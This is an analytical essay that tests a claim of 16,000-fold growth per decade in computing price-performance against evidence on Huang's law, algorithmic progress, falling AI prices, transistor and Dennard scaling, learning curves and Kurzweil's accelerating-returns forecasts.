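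Recent estimates of training compute may be too high, because companies publish few figures and outsiders have to infer the rest. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically exceeded the true amounts. He writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

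### Huang's law

In February 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the processing of large language models had become a million times faster in ten years. That is a doubling about every six months, and over 60 times the claimed 16,000-fold growth per decade. But Huang credited new algorithms and AI models as well as new chips, systems and connections between them. His figure was for the speed of one kind of work, with no adjustment for the cost of the hardware.

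"Huang's law" is a more modest claim about GPUs. In 2018 Huang said that Nvidia's GPUs had become 25 times as fast in five years, or 625-fold per decade. He also gave the example of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012 that originally took six days to train on two GPUs. A newer Nvidia server with 16 GPUs could train it in 18 minutes, about 500 times as fast. The gain per GPU was therefore closer to 60-fold, including any improvement in software.

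Nvidia defines Huang's Law as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year, according to Merritt's post on the company's blog, *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*. This would give a factor of 1,024 per decade. Merritt's later post, *Heeding Huang's Law*, reports that a single GPU had become 1,000 times as fast at inference, the running of trained models, over the past decade. HotHardware's *You've Heard Of Moore's Law For CPUs* notes that this compares the K20X with the H100.

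Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke the 1,000-fold gain into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 |
| More complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 |

According to StatNano (2023), Dally said the biggest gain came from number formats. The area of a circuit that multiplies two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so cutting the length from 32 bits to 8 lets a designer fit about 16 times as many multipliers in the same space. Complex instructions let a chip do many multiplications and additions per command, which saves fetching and decoding a command for each one. With sparsity, the chip skips some of the model's numbers that are zero, which helps only if the developers have prepared the model for it. Moving to smaller transistors, from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre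 one, gave only a 2.5-fold gain, according to Wccftech's *Huang's Law Is The Catalyst That Drove NVDIA's 1000x Chip Speedup*.

The 1,000-fold gain is per chip, not per dollar. It also counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. Weighting operations by their length in bits, as Gray and Epoch AI do, reduces the gain to 250-fold. If the price of a chip rose as much between the K20X and the H100 as it did between the P100 and the GB300, about 5.5-fold, performance per dollar grew about 45-fold, well within the range of measured growth in price-performance.

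Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, updates the figure to a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years, or about 1,200-fold per decade. He again attributes much of the gain to number formats, which have now shrunk from 32 bits to 4. This source of growth is running out because a 4-bit number can be halved only twice before it reaches one bit.

If Huang's million-fold figure and Dally's 1,000-fold figure describe roughly the same decade, faster chips account for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 1,000 would have to come from using more chips together and from better software and models.

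### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so AI can become cheaper even when hardware does not improve. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by the rate of decline in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. By this definition, better training data also counts as algorithmic progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, for each model. They assumed that

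*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the effect of more compute on capability, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models of the same generation share their algorithms and data, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average value of *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. For *C* to stay the same while *b* rises by 0.297, ln *F* must fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77. Training compute therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

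The same equation shows how much of AI's overall progress comes from algorithms. Fivefold growth in training compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, to the capability score each year, while better algorithms add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for the most capable models. If the estimate of *k* is right, compute and algorithms have therefore contributed about equally.

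Kaplan writes that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to his figures, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier used fewer training operations than the largest models of 2025, so more compute cannot explain why they were better. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so progress in algorithms may itself depend on spending on chips.

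The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The range across the three Llama generations runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year, mostly because the estimates of *k* differ. The estimate may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The models' prediction error has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. More compute and better algorithms both reduce this error, so the acceleration alone does not show which was responsible.

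Algorithmic progress may also be slower for people with small budgets. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little or do harm in small training runs, and become more useful as compute grows. A developer who spends the same amount every year would miss some of these algorithms' benefit.

An experiment with small models found slower progress, as this would predict. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.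 The small scale may not fully explain the slower rate, because the experiment also used fairly easy tests and only public methods.

### The price of a fixed result

The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls as hardware and algorithms improve and as competition reduces profit margins. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and found that the price fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, it would fall 16,000-fold in less than four years.

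In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents per question. The price fell roughly 725-fold, more than any chip improved in the same period.

The 13-fold rate is an average, and prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One explanation they suggest is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until their competitors catch up. The table's figure of 140 billion-fold per decade is the average rate compounded over ten years, but the price of reaching any one score is unlikely to keep falling at that rate for that long.

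*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After also dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to algorithms, which alone would compound to 59,000-fold over a decade.

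These price falls apply to performance that was already available. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and did more computing for each answer. On one science benchmark, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending.

Prices across the whole market have also fallen more slowly than the prices of the cheapest models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a price index from 21,024 listed prices, adjusted for the models' capabilities. The price per token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, prices would fall only about 160-fold in a decade, though the uncertainty is large. The price per completed task did not clearly fall, but Zhu had too little data on tasks to test Roodman and Bye's result.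 The two estimates also measure different things, since Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu's index covers models of all prices.

### Counting everything a dollar achieves

The best argument for including algorithmic progress in the claim is that people buy computing for its results. A company that uses AI to translate documents doesn't care whether the price fell because chips became cheaper or because the model needed fewer operations. Even if only operations are counted, the gains from shorter number formats depend partly on progress in algorithms. A 4-bit operation is useful for AI only because researchers discovered that neural networks can tolerate such imprecise numbers.

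Suleyman argues for considering all the gains together and gives the example of training BERT, an early language model. Training took 167 minutes on eight Nvidia V100 chips in 2020 and 5.5 minutes on eight H100s in 2023, about 30 times as fast. At that rate, speed would grow more than 80,000-fold in a decade. But a more recent result, 3.4 minutes on eight GB200s, is about 49 times as fast as the 2020 result. Over those five years, the rate was equivalent to 2,400-fold per decade. None of these figures accounts for the higher prices of newer chips.

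Suleyman also counts gains from using more chips, though the argument about results per dollar does not justify counting them. Training BERT was 16.5 times as fast on 256 H100s as on eight. That took 32 times as many chips, so each run used about twice as much chip time and would have cost about twice as much at a fixed hourly price per chip.

If the claim included algorithmic progress but not higher spending, it would be about results per dollar, which equal operations per dollar multiplied by results per operation. Epoch AI estimates that operations per dollar grow 1.49-fold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that results per operation grow threefold a year. Together, these rates give about 4.5-fold growth a year, or 3 million-fold per decade, which is far more than 16,000-fold. Patel and Han's slower rate of algorithmic progress comes closest to the claim, at about 30,000-fold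 per decade, but it applies to small training runs.

The claim would also no longer apply to computing in general. A scientist who runs the same weather simulation every year benefits from cheaper operations but not from better language models. Early forecasters of brain-scale hardware also needed the price of operations, because they had fixed the number of operations in advance. And a forecast that includes algorithmic progress as a separate factor would count it twice if the growth rate for computing already included it.

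## Where exponential hardware trends come from

Price-performance rises when chip makers fit more transistors per dollar of silicon, when those transistors do more arithmetic per second, or when the same chip becomes cheaper to make. For about thirty years, shrinking transistors made them both cheaper and faster. Since about 2005, shrinking them has added little speed, and most of the growth in the price-performance of AI chips has come from designs specialized for one kind of work.

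### Smaller transistors

Chip makers print circuits onto thin discs of silicon, and the cost of a chip depends more on its area than on the number of transistors in it. If every length in a circuit shrinks by a factor of *s*, each transistor is 1/*s* as long and 1/*s* as wide, so *s*² times as many fit on the same area of silicon.

Doubling the number of transistors in a given area requires dividing every length by √2, or about 1.41, which makes it about 30% shorter. Doing this every two years gives five doublings in a decade, so lengths shrink 5.7-fold and the same area holds 32 times as many transistors. If silicon costs the same per unit of area, a dollar buys 32 times as many. Lengths would have to shrink about 126-fold in ten years for miniaturisation alone to deliver the claimed 16,000-fold growth.

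Transistors have little room left to shrink. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) noted that the smallest features of chips were already approaching the size of atoms. Engineers can also stack transistors. Peddie reports in *IBM pushes chips below 1 nm* that IBM's stacked design could put nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip and reach commercial production within five years. But each extra layer needs its own manufacturing steps, so stacking lowers the cost per transistor less than shrinking would.

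The newest record of transistor counts is the MIT Processor Database, which MIT announced on 17 November 2026. *MIT processor database just released* (Koomey, 2026) reports that Jonathan Koomey, who studies trends in computing, and his colleague Zachary Schmidt began collecting data on general-purpose processors (CPUs) about five years before the announcement and later collaborated with Neil Thompson of MIT. The database now also covers GPUs.

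In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey gave a first look at how transistor counts have grown. He averaged the counts for the CPUs released in each year from 1975 to 2025, fitted a trend, and compared it with a line that doubles every two years. He concluded that Moore's law is definitely slowing.

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of a cruder dataset, a Wikipedia table, found that transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years between 1970 and 2026 (95% confidence interval 2.05 to 2.20). That is about 26-fold growth per decade, compared with 32-fold if counts doubled every two years. After fifty years, a chip on the two-year trend would have 2.7 times as many transistors as one on the fitted trend.

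The doubling time rose from 2.08 to 2.44 years in the newer half of the data. At that pace, chips would fall behind a two-year doubling by almost another factor of two each decade. The rise could be due to chance (p = 0.16), because recent processors vary so much in size that the trend is hard to measure. A slowdown is still likely, because Koomey's conclusion rests on a more carefully assembled dataset. But a two- or threefold shortfall is too small to explain most of the drop in price-performance growth. For ordinary processors, computing per dollar grew at a rate of about 90-fold per decade in the early 2000s, but only about 8-fold in the ten years after 2005.

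### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed how to shrink transistors without increasing the heat per unit of chip area. Their method lowers the voltage by the same factor as the transistor's dimensions, which keeps the electric field inside the transistor constant.

A transistor is a switch that turns on when charge builds up on its gate, a conductor on top of a thin insulating layer. The gate's capacitance *C* is the charge it holds per volt. To switch the next transistor, a current *I* has to deliver a charge of *CV* to its gate, where *V* is the voltage. This takes time proportional to *CV*/*I*. Each switch uses energy proportional to *CV*², so a transistor that switches *f* times per second uses power proportional to *fCV*². The table shows what happens when lengths and voltage both shrink by a factor of *s*.

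| Quantity | Formula | Multiplied by | For *s* = 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | *V* | 1/*s* | 0.71 |
| Gate capacitance | gate area ÷ insulator thickness | 1/*s* | 0.71 |
| Current | (width ÷ length) × capacitance per area × *V*² | 1/*s* | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | *CV*/*I* | 1/*s* | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | 1 ÷ delay | *s* | 1.41 |
| Power per transistor | *fCV*² | 1/*s*² | 0.50 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 1 ÷ transistor area | *s*² | 2.00 |
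| Power per unit of area | product of the two rows above | 1 | 1.00 |

With *s*² times as many transistors, each switching *s* times as often, a chip of the same area can do *s*³ times as much work for the same power. One generation gives a factor of 2.8, and five generations give about 180. This is an upper limit, because designers have to find a use for all the extra transistors. David House of Intel allowed for rising clock speeds when he estimated that chip performance doubled every 18 months, or 100-fold per decade. Even at the upper limit, 16,000-fold growth per decade would require a new generation every 13 months.

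Clock speeds rose faster than Dennard scaling predicts, from about 5 megahertz in the IBM personal computer of 1981 to 2 gigahertz in 2000. That is about 23-fold per decade, compared with a predicted 5.7-fold over five generations. Better circuit design accounts for part of the difference. Manufacturers also held voltages steady through some generations instead of lowering them. At a constant voltage, current rises by a factor of *s* and delay falls by a factor of *s*², so clock speed can double in a single generation. But power per unit area rises by a factor of *s*³, or 2.8-fold, and the chip gets hotter.

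Manufacturers could not return to the original rule because of leakage. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but some current flows even below it. This leakage is proportional to 10^(−*V*ₜ/*S*), where *V*ₜ is the threshold voltage and *S* is at least 60 millivolts at room temperature. *S* depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor, so lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt multiplies the leakage by up to 46. If the threshold is not lowered, the supply voltage must stay well above it, or the transistor will switch slowly. Electrons also began to tunnel through the insulating layer as it became thinner.

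Once voltage stops falling, shrinking transistors without changing the clock speed cuts the power each one uses only to 1/*s* of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area produces 1.41 times as much heat. Faster clocks would add to the heat, and in 2004 Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, because of heat. Clock speeds have stayed at a few gigahertz since.

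If a chip's cooling does not improve, only a fraction 1/*s* of its transistors can switch at full speed after each shrink. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. The work a given area can do then grows only by a factor of *s* per generation, or 5.7-fold per decade instead of 180-fold. That is close to the growth in computing per dollar that Coyle and Hampton found for ordinary processors after 2005, though prices and the choice of benchmarks also affect their figure.

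Nvidia's chips show the same weakness. If the names of the 28-nanometre and 5-nanometre processes were real lengths, *s* would be 5.6, and Dennard scaling would have given a factor of about 180. Dally's breakdown has a factor of only 2.5. The names no longer match any length on the chip, so features shrank by less than the names suggest, but that explains only part of the gap.

### Parallel and specialised chips

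Google's *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), a talk about the company's AI chip, estimates that microprocessors became a million times faster in forty years, or about 32-fold per decade. Faster clocks account for about a thousandfold, and changes in design for the rest:

- Processors went from handling 8 bits at a time to 64, a factor of 8.
- They went from needing 4 to 10 clock cycles per instruction to completing four or more instructions per cycle, a factor of 10 to 20.
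- They went from one core (a complete processor within the chip) to 16, a factor of 16.

Making processor words longer than 64 bits brings little benefit, because few programs need larger whole numbers. A processor can run several instructions at once only if none depends on another's result. Extra cores help only with work that programmers can divide among them.

Amdahl's law gives the limit on that kind of gain. Végh (2017), in *How Amdahl's law restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers*, writes it as

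1/*S* = (1 − *α*) + *α*/*k*,

where *S* is the speedup, *k* is the number of processors, and *α* is the share of the original running time that they can divide. If *α* is 90%, 16 cores make a program 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Coordination between processors adds to the part that cannot be split. In Végh's data on early supercomputers, a Fujitsu machine with 512 processors ran a standard test at 29% efficiency, and an Intel machine with the same number ran it at 3%. In effect, the two machines did the work of about 150 and 15 perfectly used processors.

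Neural networks suit parallel chips well because most of their arithmetic is multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), and a chip can calculate each entry of the result separately. But more cores take up more silicon, so they raise computing per dollar only if transistors are getting cheaper or the new cores use fewer of them.

Specialised chips can do more arithmetic with the same transistors and power. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that a typical CPU core uses 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to carry out one instruction, while adding two 16-bit numbers takes 0.032 picojoules. Nearly all the energy goes into fetching the instruction, decoding it and organising the work. Since heat now limits how fast chips can run, any energy a designer saves can go into more arithmetic.

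Matrix units, which run the most complex instructions in Dally's breakdown, avoid most of this overhead. For a single multiply-and-add on one of Nvidia's GPUs, overhead was 2,000% of the energy used for arithmetic. For a matrix instruction on 8-bit numbers, it is 16%. The total energy for a given amount of arithmetic has therefore fallen from 21 times the energy of the arithmetic alone to 1.16 times, an 18-fold improvement. Removing the remaining overhead would allow only 16% more arithmetic for the same energy. Nvidia got a one-time increase in peak speed when it introduced matrix units with the V100 chip, which reached 125 trillion operations per second, almost six times the 21 trillion of the previous P100.

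Number formats can still get shorter, but not by much. Dally gives the area of a multiplier as 7,700 square micrometres for 32-bit numbers with a fractional part and 282 for 8-bit whole numbers. About 27 of the smaller multipliers fit in the space of one larger one, and each uses about an eighteenth of the energy. The drawback is rounding error. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and if these are evenly spaced whole numbers, rounding can change a value by up to 33%. Dally proposes spacing the values logarithmically, which cuts the largest error to 9%, and giving each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. Such methods may make even shorter formats usable, but going from four bits to one would gain at most another factor of 16.

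Nvidia's chips use sparsity to skip two of every four numbers stored in a model. Skipping more would bring larger gains, but how much a chip can skip depends on the model. According to *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025), developers can fit current models to a regular pattern of zeros with some tuning, but irregularly placed zeros become worthwhile only if models contain more of them. The paper also treats sparsity and short formats as two ways to reduce the average number of bits a chip stores and processes for each number. If so, a model that already uses very short numbers may have less to gain from sparsity.

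Number formats, complex instructions and sparsity together account for a factor of 400 in Dally's 1,000-fold gain. Merritt reports that Dally expects Huang's law to continue through simpler number formats, sparser models and better circuits for memory and communication. This forecast is plausible for some years, since GPUs have already moved from 8-bit to 4-bit formats. But another 400-fold gain from the same sources would be much harder, because there is little instruction overhead left to remove.

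Specialisation, which seems to replace transistor shrinking, may also depend on it. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) describes an "accelerator wall": specialised designs gain by making the best use of a given number of transistors, so designers run out of improvements when that number stops growing. *Trends in Processor Architecture* adds that a specialised unit costs more per application, because fewer applications share its development cost. But it suggests that the end of Moore's law could make transistors much cheaper, since manufacturers would no longer have to replace their equipment so often. Demand for AI chips is also now large enough to pay for specialised designs, which weakens the objection about cost.

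### Learning curves

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of the cost of making aeroplanes. It gave rise to Wright's law, which states that the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. As a formula,

*c* = *c*₀ (*Q*/*Q*₀)^(−*w*),

where *c* is the cost per unit, *Q* is the total produced so far, and *c*₀ and *Q*₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*).

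The law does not mention time, but it produces an exponential trend if output grows exponentially. If *Q* = *Q*₀e^(*rt*), where *t* is time in years and *r* is the growth rate, then

*c* = *c*₀e^(−*wrt*).

The cost falls at a steady rate of *wr* per year, so it falls faster when learning is faster (a higher *w*) or output grows faster (a higher *r*).

Suppose that the cost of computing falls by 40% with each doubling of cumulative output. A 16,000-fold improvement in price-performance requires about 14 halvings of cost, and therefore about 19 doublings of output (0.6¹⁹ ≈ 1/2¹⁴). Cumulative output would have to double every 6.3 months, growing about 520,000-fold in ten years. Total spending would have to rise only about 32-fold, because each unit would cost a sixteen-thousandth as much.

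A 40% fall per doubling is realistic for computer hardware. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates learning rates for 51 products and technologies. The table converts some of its results into factors per decade.

| Technology | Fall in cost per decade | Growth in cumulative output per decade | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
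| Hard disks | 380-fold | 440-fold | 47% |
| Transistors | 145-fold | 340-fold | 45% |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 86-fold | 570-fold | 38% |
| Laser diodes | 19-fold | 3,800-fold | 17% |
| Solar panels | 3.4-fold | 24-fold | 23% |
| Beer | 1.4-fold | 4.3-fold | 15% |
| The claim, with 40% learning | 16,000-fold | 520,000-fold | 40% |

Of the 51 technologies, hard disks had the fastest fall in cost, at about a fortieth of the 16,000-fold per decade that the claim requires. The claim is hard to meet because cumulative production would have to grow 520,000-fold per decade. Cumulative production of transistors grew 340-fold per decade, and none of the 51 technologies came near the required growth.

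Sales of AI chips have grown faster, with the computing power sold each quarter rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Computing power per dollar rises 1.49-fold a year in Epoch AI's trend. If cumulative output has grown as fast as quarterly sales, these rates imply that cost falls by about 26% each time cumulative output doubles. At that learning rate, 16,000-fold growth in a decade would need 32 doublings, which would raise cumulative output more than four billion-fold and spending nearly 300,000-fold. The estimate is rough because it uses the prices buyers pay, which include Nvidia's large profit margins, but the claim would be feasible only if correcting for that raised the learning rate a great deal.

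Wright's law attributes falling costs to growing production. The alternative, a generalised form of Moore's law, is that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of how much companies produce. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on 62 technologies. It fitted each law to the early part of a technology's record, forecast the later part, and measured the error. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

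The results were similar because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, and in that case the two laws make the same predictions. Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different statistical model and again found almost no difference. They also showed that the data rarely separate the two laws because total production to date rises smoothly even when yearly production fluctuates. A good test would need technologies whose production had stalled or collapsed, and the datasets contain few.

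Nagy and colleagues found some evidence of learning by testing a third hypothesis, that costs depend only on how much a company makes each year. This would be true if the savings came from large factories and bulk buying. The hypothesis gave worse short-term forecasts than Wright's law, so past production seems to matter as well as current scale.

There are good reasons to doubt that production is the whole cause. When a product becomes cheaper, people buy more of it, so falling costs can increase production. Lafond and colleagues also cite work in which technologies improved greatly with little added production experience. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied improvements in making a fixed design. Chip makers, however, replace their designs every few years, and much of the gain comes from the new design.

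Sales of AI chips surged in 2023, but computing per dollar rose sharply only when the Blackwell generation arrived. In this case, the timing of new designs affected computing per dollar more than the number of chips produced did, though Nvidia's manufacturing costs may have fallen sooner without the savings reaching buyers.

If cause is left aside, past trends can still show how surprising a given rate would be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of 53 technologies as a steady trend with random yearly shocks. In the simplest version, a forecast *τ* years ahead has an error with variance

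*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock to the logarithm of cost, and *m* is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from shocks that build up over time. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, and grows faster as the forecast reaches further ahead.

For transistors, *K* is 0.24 and the data cover 38 years, so *m* is 37. The standard error of a ten-year forecast is about 0.86 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.4. The trend gives a 145-fold fall in cost over ten years, and a 16,000-fold fall would be more than five standard errors beyond that. Ordinary variation around the transistor trend could not produce such a rate. This calculation does not give a probability for the claim, because cost per transistor is a different quantity from cost per operation and the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes.

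### Roadmaps and expectations

Coordination among suppliers, rather than learning or miniaturisation, helps explain why chips improved so regularly. A new generation needs new printing machines, materials and design software, usually from different companies, and a supplier that is ready two years early has no customers until the others catch up. For decades the industry coordinated this work by publishing a shared roadmap of what each generation would require and when. Hennessy (2026), in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, describes it as a widely accepted plan that lasted 25 years.

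Many people have concluded that Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy, in that transistor counts doubled partly because the industry expected them to. A chip maker that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to do the same or lose customers. Engineers therefore treated the prediction as a design target, and suppliers and software companies planned around it.

Expectations cannot be the full explanation, because they do not produce exponential improvement in most products. If carmakers agreed on a roadmap to a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, about six doublings beyond the most efficient cars, they would still fail. Chips were different because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts, so engineers could keep doubling the count by repeatedly cutting the parts' dimensions by 30%. Users also had to want the extra computing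 power, and sales had to grow enough to pay for more expensive factories.

The end of Dennard scaling is evidence for the same view. Intel had planned for faster clocks, but planning did not stop the leakage. Roadmaps probably made progress steadier and kept the industry close to the fastest pace that physics and budgets allowed, but they could not set the pace freely. The shared roadmap ended about ten years ago because it had become too hard, according to Hennessy, and the time between generations has been growing.

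Huang's law now plays a similar role within one company. Merritt quotes Dally as saying that rapid growth in language models has been "setting the pace" for Nvidia, which feels it has to meet the demand. Nvidia can change its number formats and instructions without waiting for the industry to agree, so it can move faster than the old roadmap. But it still depends on outside manufacturers for smaller transistors and on memory makers for bandwidth, where progress has been much slower.

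## Whether a succession of technologies makes growth accelerate

Today's chips are unlikely to improve 16,000-fold in a decade, but a new technology might replace them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that the basic technology of computers has changed several times since 1900, and concluded that growth had sped up along the way. If they are right, a growth rate measured over the past ten or twenty years will underestimate growth over the next ten.

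### The accelerating curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted the speed of 49 famous calculators and computers from the whole of the twentieth century, measured per $1,000 after inflation. His argument runs as follows:

- Computing per dollar has risen since about 1900 through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.
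- Each technology follows an S-curve, in which it improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off as engineers exhaust its potential.
- When one technology levels off, another takes over, so overall growth continues.
- The growth rate itself rises, because better computers help engineers to design the next ones and because a more useful technology attracts more money.

Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

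This is faster-than-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, exponential growth makes a straight line, while Kurzweil's data curve upwards. He fitted them with the formula

log₁₀ *S* = 6 × 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100) − 11,

where *S* is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys and *y* is the year. The slope of this curve becomes 3.4 times as steep every century, so the doubling time in years is

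*d* = 4.1 ÷ 3.4^((*y* − 1900)/100).

That gives doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950, 1.2 years in 2000 and about ten and a half months in 2026. Even this curve implies growth of only about 4,500-fold between 2026 and 2036. Growth first reaches 16,000-fold in the decade from roughly 2038 to 2048.

Moravec reached a similar result with 150 machines. In his data, computing improved a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and was improving a thousandfold every ten years by the late 1990s. The time needed for a thousandfold gain fell from 40 years to 20 and then to 10. If it fell again, to about seven years, growth would match the claimed 16,000-fold per decade.

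The agreement between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks. *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century* lists Moravec's data among the sources for a later version of Kurzweil's chart.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found statistical support for some kind of speed-up. They examined six long records of progress in storing, transmitting and processing information, and rejected steady exponential growth for all six. A hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date and so must fail before then, did better than Kurzweil's formula in four of the records. Two exponential trends joined at a breakpoint did better than the hyperbola in five. The differences were too small to show which pattern was correct, but the choice matters for forecasting. If the two-trend model is right, growth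 sped up once and has been steady since, so there is no reason to expect it to speed up again. Nagy and colleagues also warned that a good fit to the past may not predict the future.

### Why the growth rate might rise

Kurzweil's explanation for the acceleration is a feedback loop. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, puts it into equations. Let *V* be computing per dollar, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount that people spend on computing each year. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use, *N* × *V*. Together, these assumptions give

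d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*,

where *k* is a constant. If spending never changes, knowledge and computing per dollar grow exponentially at the rate *kN*. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, which produces the accelerating curve.

The model does not fit Kurzweil's formula, however. The growth rate in the model rises exactly as fast as spending, so to match the formula, in which the growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, spending would have to grow by only 1.2% a year. The appendix puts spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that rate of growth, spending would have been about $300 billion in 1905, decades before anyone built an electronic computer.

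Real spending must have grown far faster than that, so the model predicts much more acceleration than Kurzweil found. The most likely reason is that improvements become harder to find, and much of the extra money goes toward overcoming that difficulty. The growth rate can then rise or fall, depending on whether spending grows faster than the difficulty.

The succession of technologies does not guarantee acceleration either. A series of S-curves can add up to steady or slowing growth. For growth to accelerate, new technologies must bring larger gains than the old ones or take over sooner. So far, they have not taken over sooner. Kurzweil's chart starts with the machines of the 1890 US census, and he dates the integrated circuit to around 1958. The four earlier technologies together therefore lasted about 68 years, as long as the integrated circuit has lasted so far.

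The largest speed-up since the 1940s also came without a change of technology. *Two centuries of productivity growth in computing* reports that growth rose sharply around 1985, in the middle of the integrated-circuit era. This could be the steep part of a single S-curve. If so, the rapid growth of the 1990s was a phase that would end, whereas under Kurzweil's formula it would be the start of even faster growth.

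### The 2023 forecast

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), used Kurzweil's argument to dispute newer estimates that computing per dollar doubles every two or three years. The poster added one point to the chart, AMD's RX 7600 graphics card, which performs 21.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $269.99. The poster then fitted an accelerating curve to the whole chart by eye, which gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023.

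The post gives two forecasts for 2030. Computing would become about ten times cheaper if the recent exponential trend continued, and about 1,000 times cheaper if the accelerating curve did. A 1,000-fold gain in seven years equals 19,000-fold per decade, which is closer to the claimed 16,000-fold than any other forecast in the literature on price-performance.

The poster gave 1,000 as a rough reading of the chart and guessed that the true figure would be at least 100. The lower end of that range fits the curve better. A 1,000-fold gain in seven years requires a doubling about every 8.4 months, but the curve's doubling time at the start of that period was 0.93 years, or about 11 months. Kurzweil's formula, which has almost the same doubling time in 2023, gives a gain of about 260-fold by 2030, or 2,800-fold per decade. The accelerating curve therefore supports a rate well above any recent measurement,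 but only about a sixth of the claimed 16,000-fold per decade.

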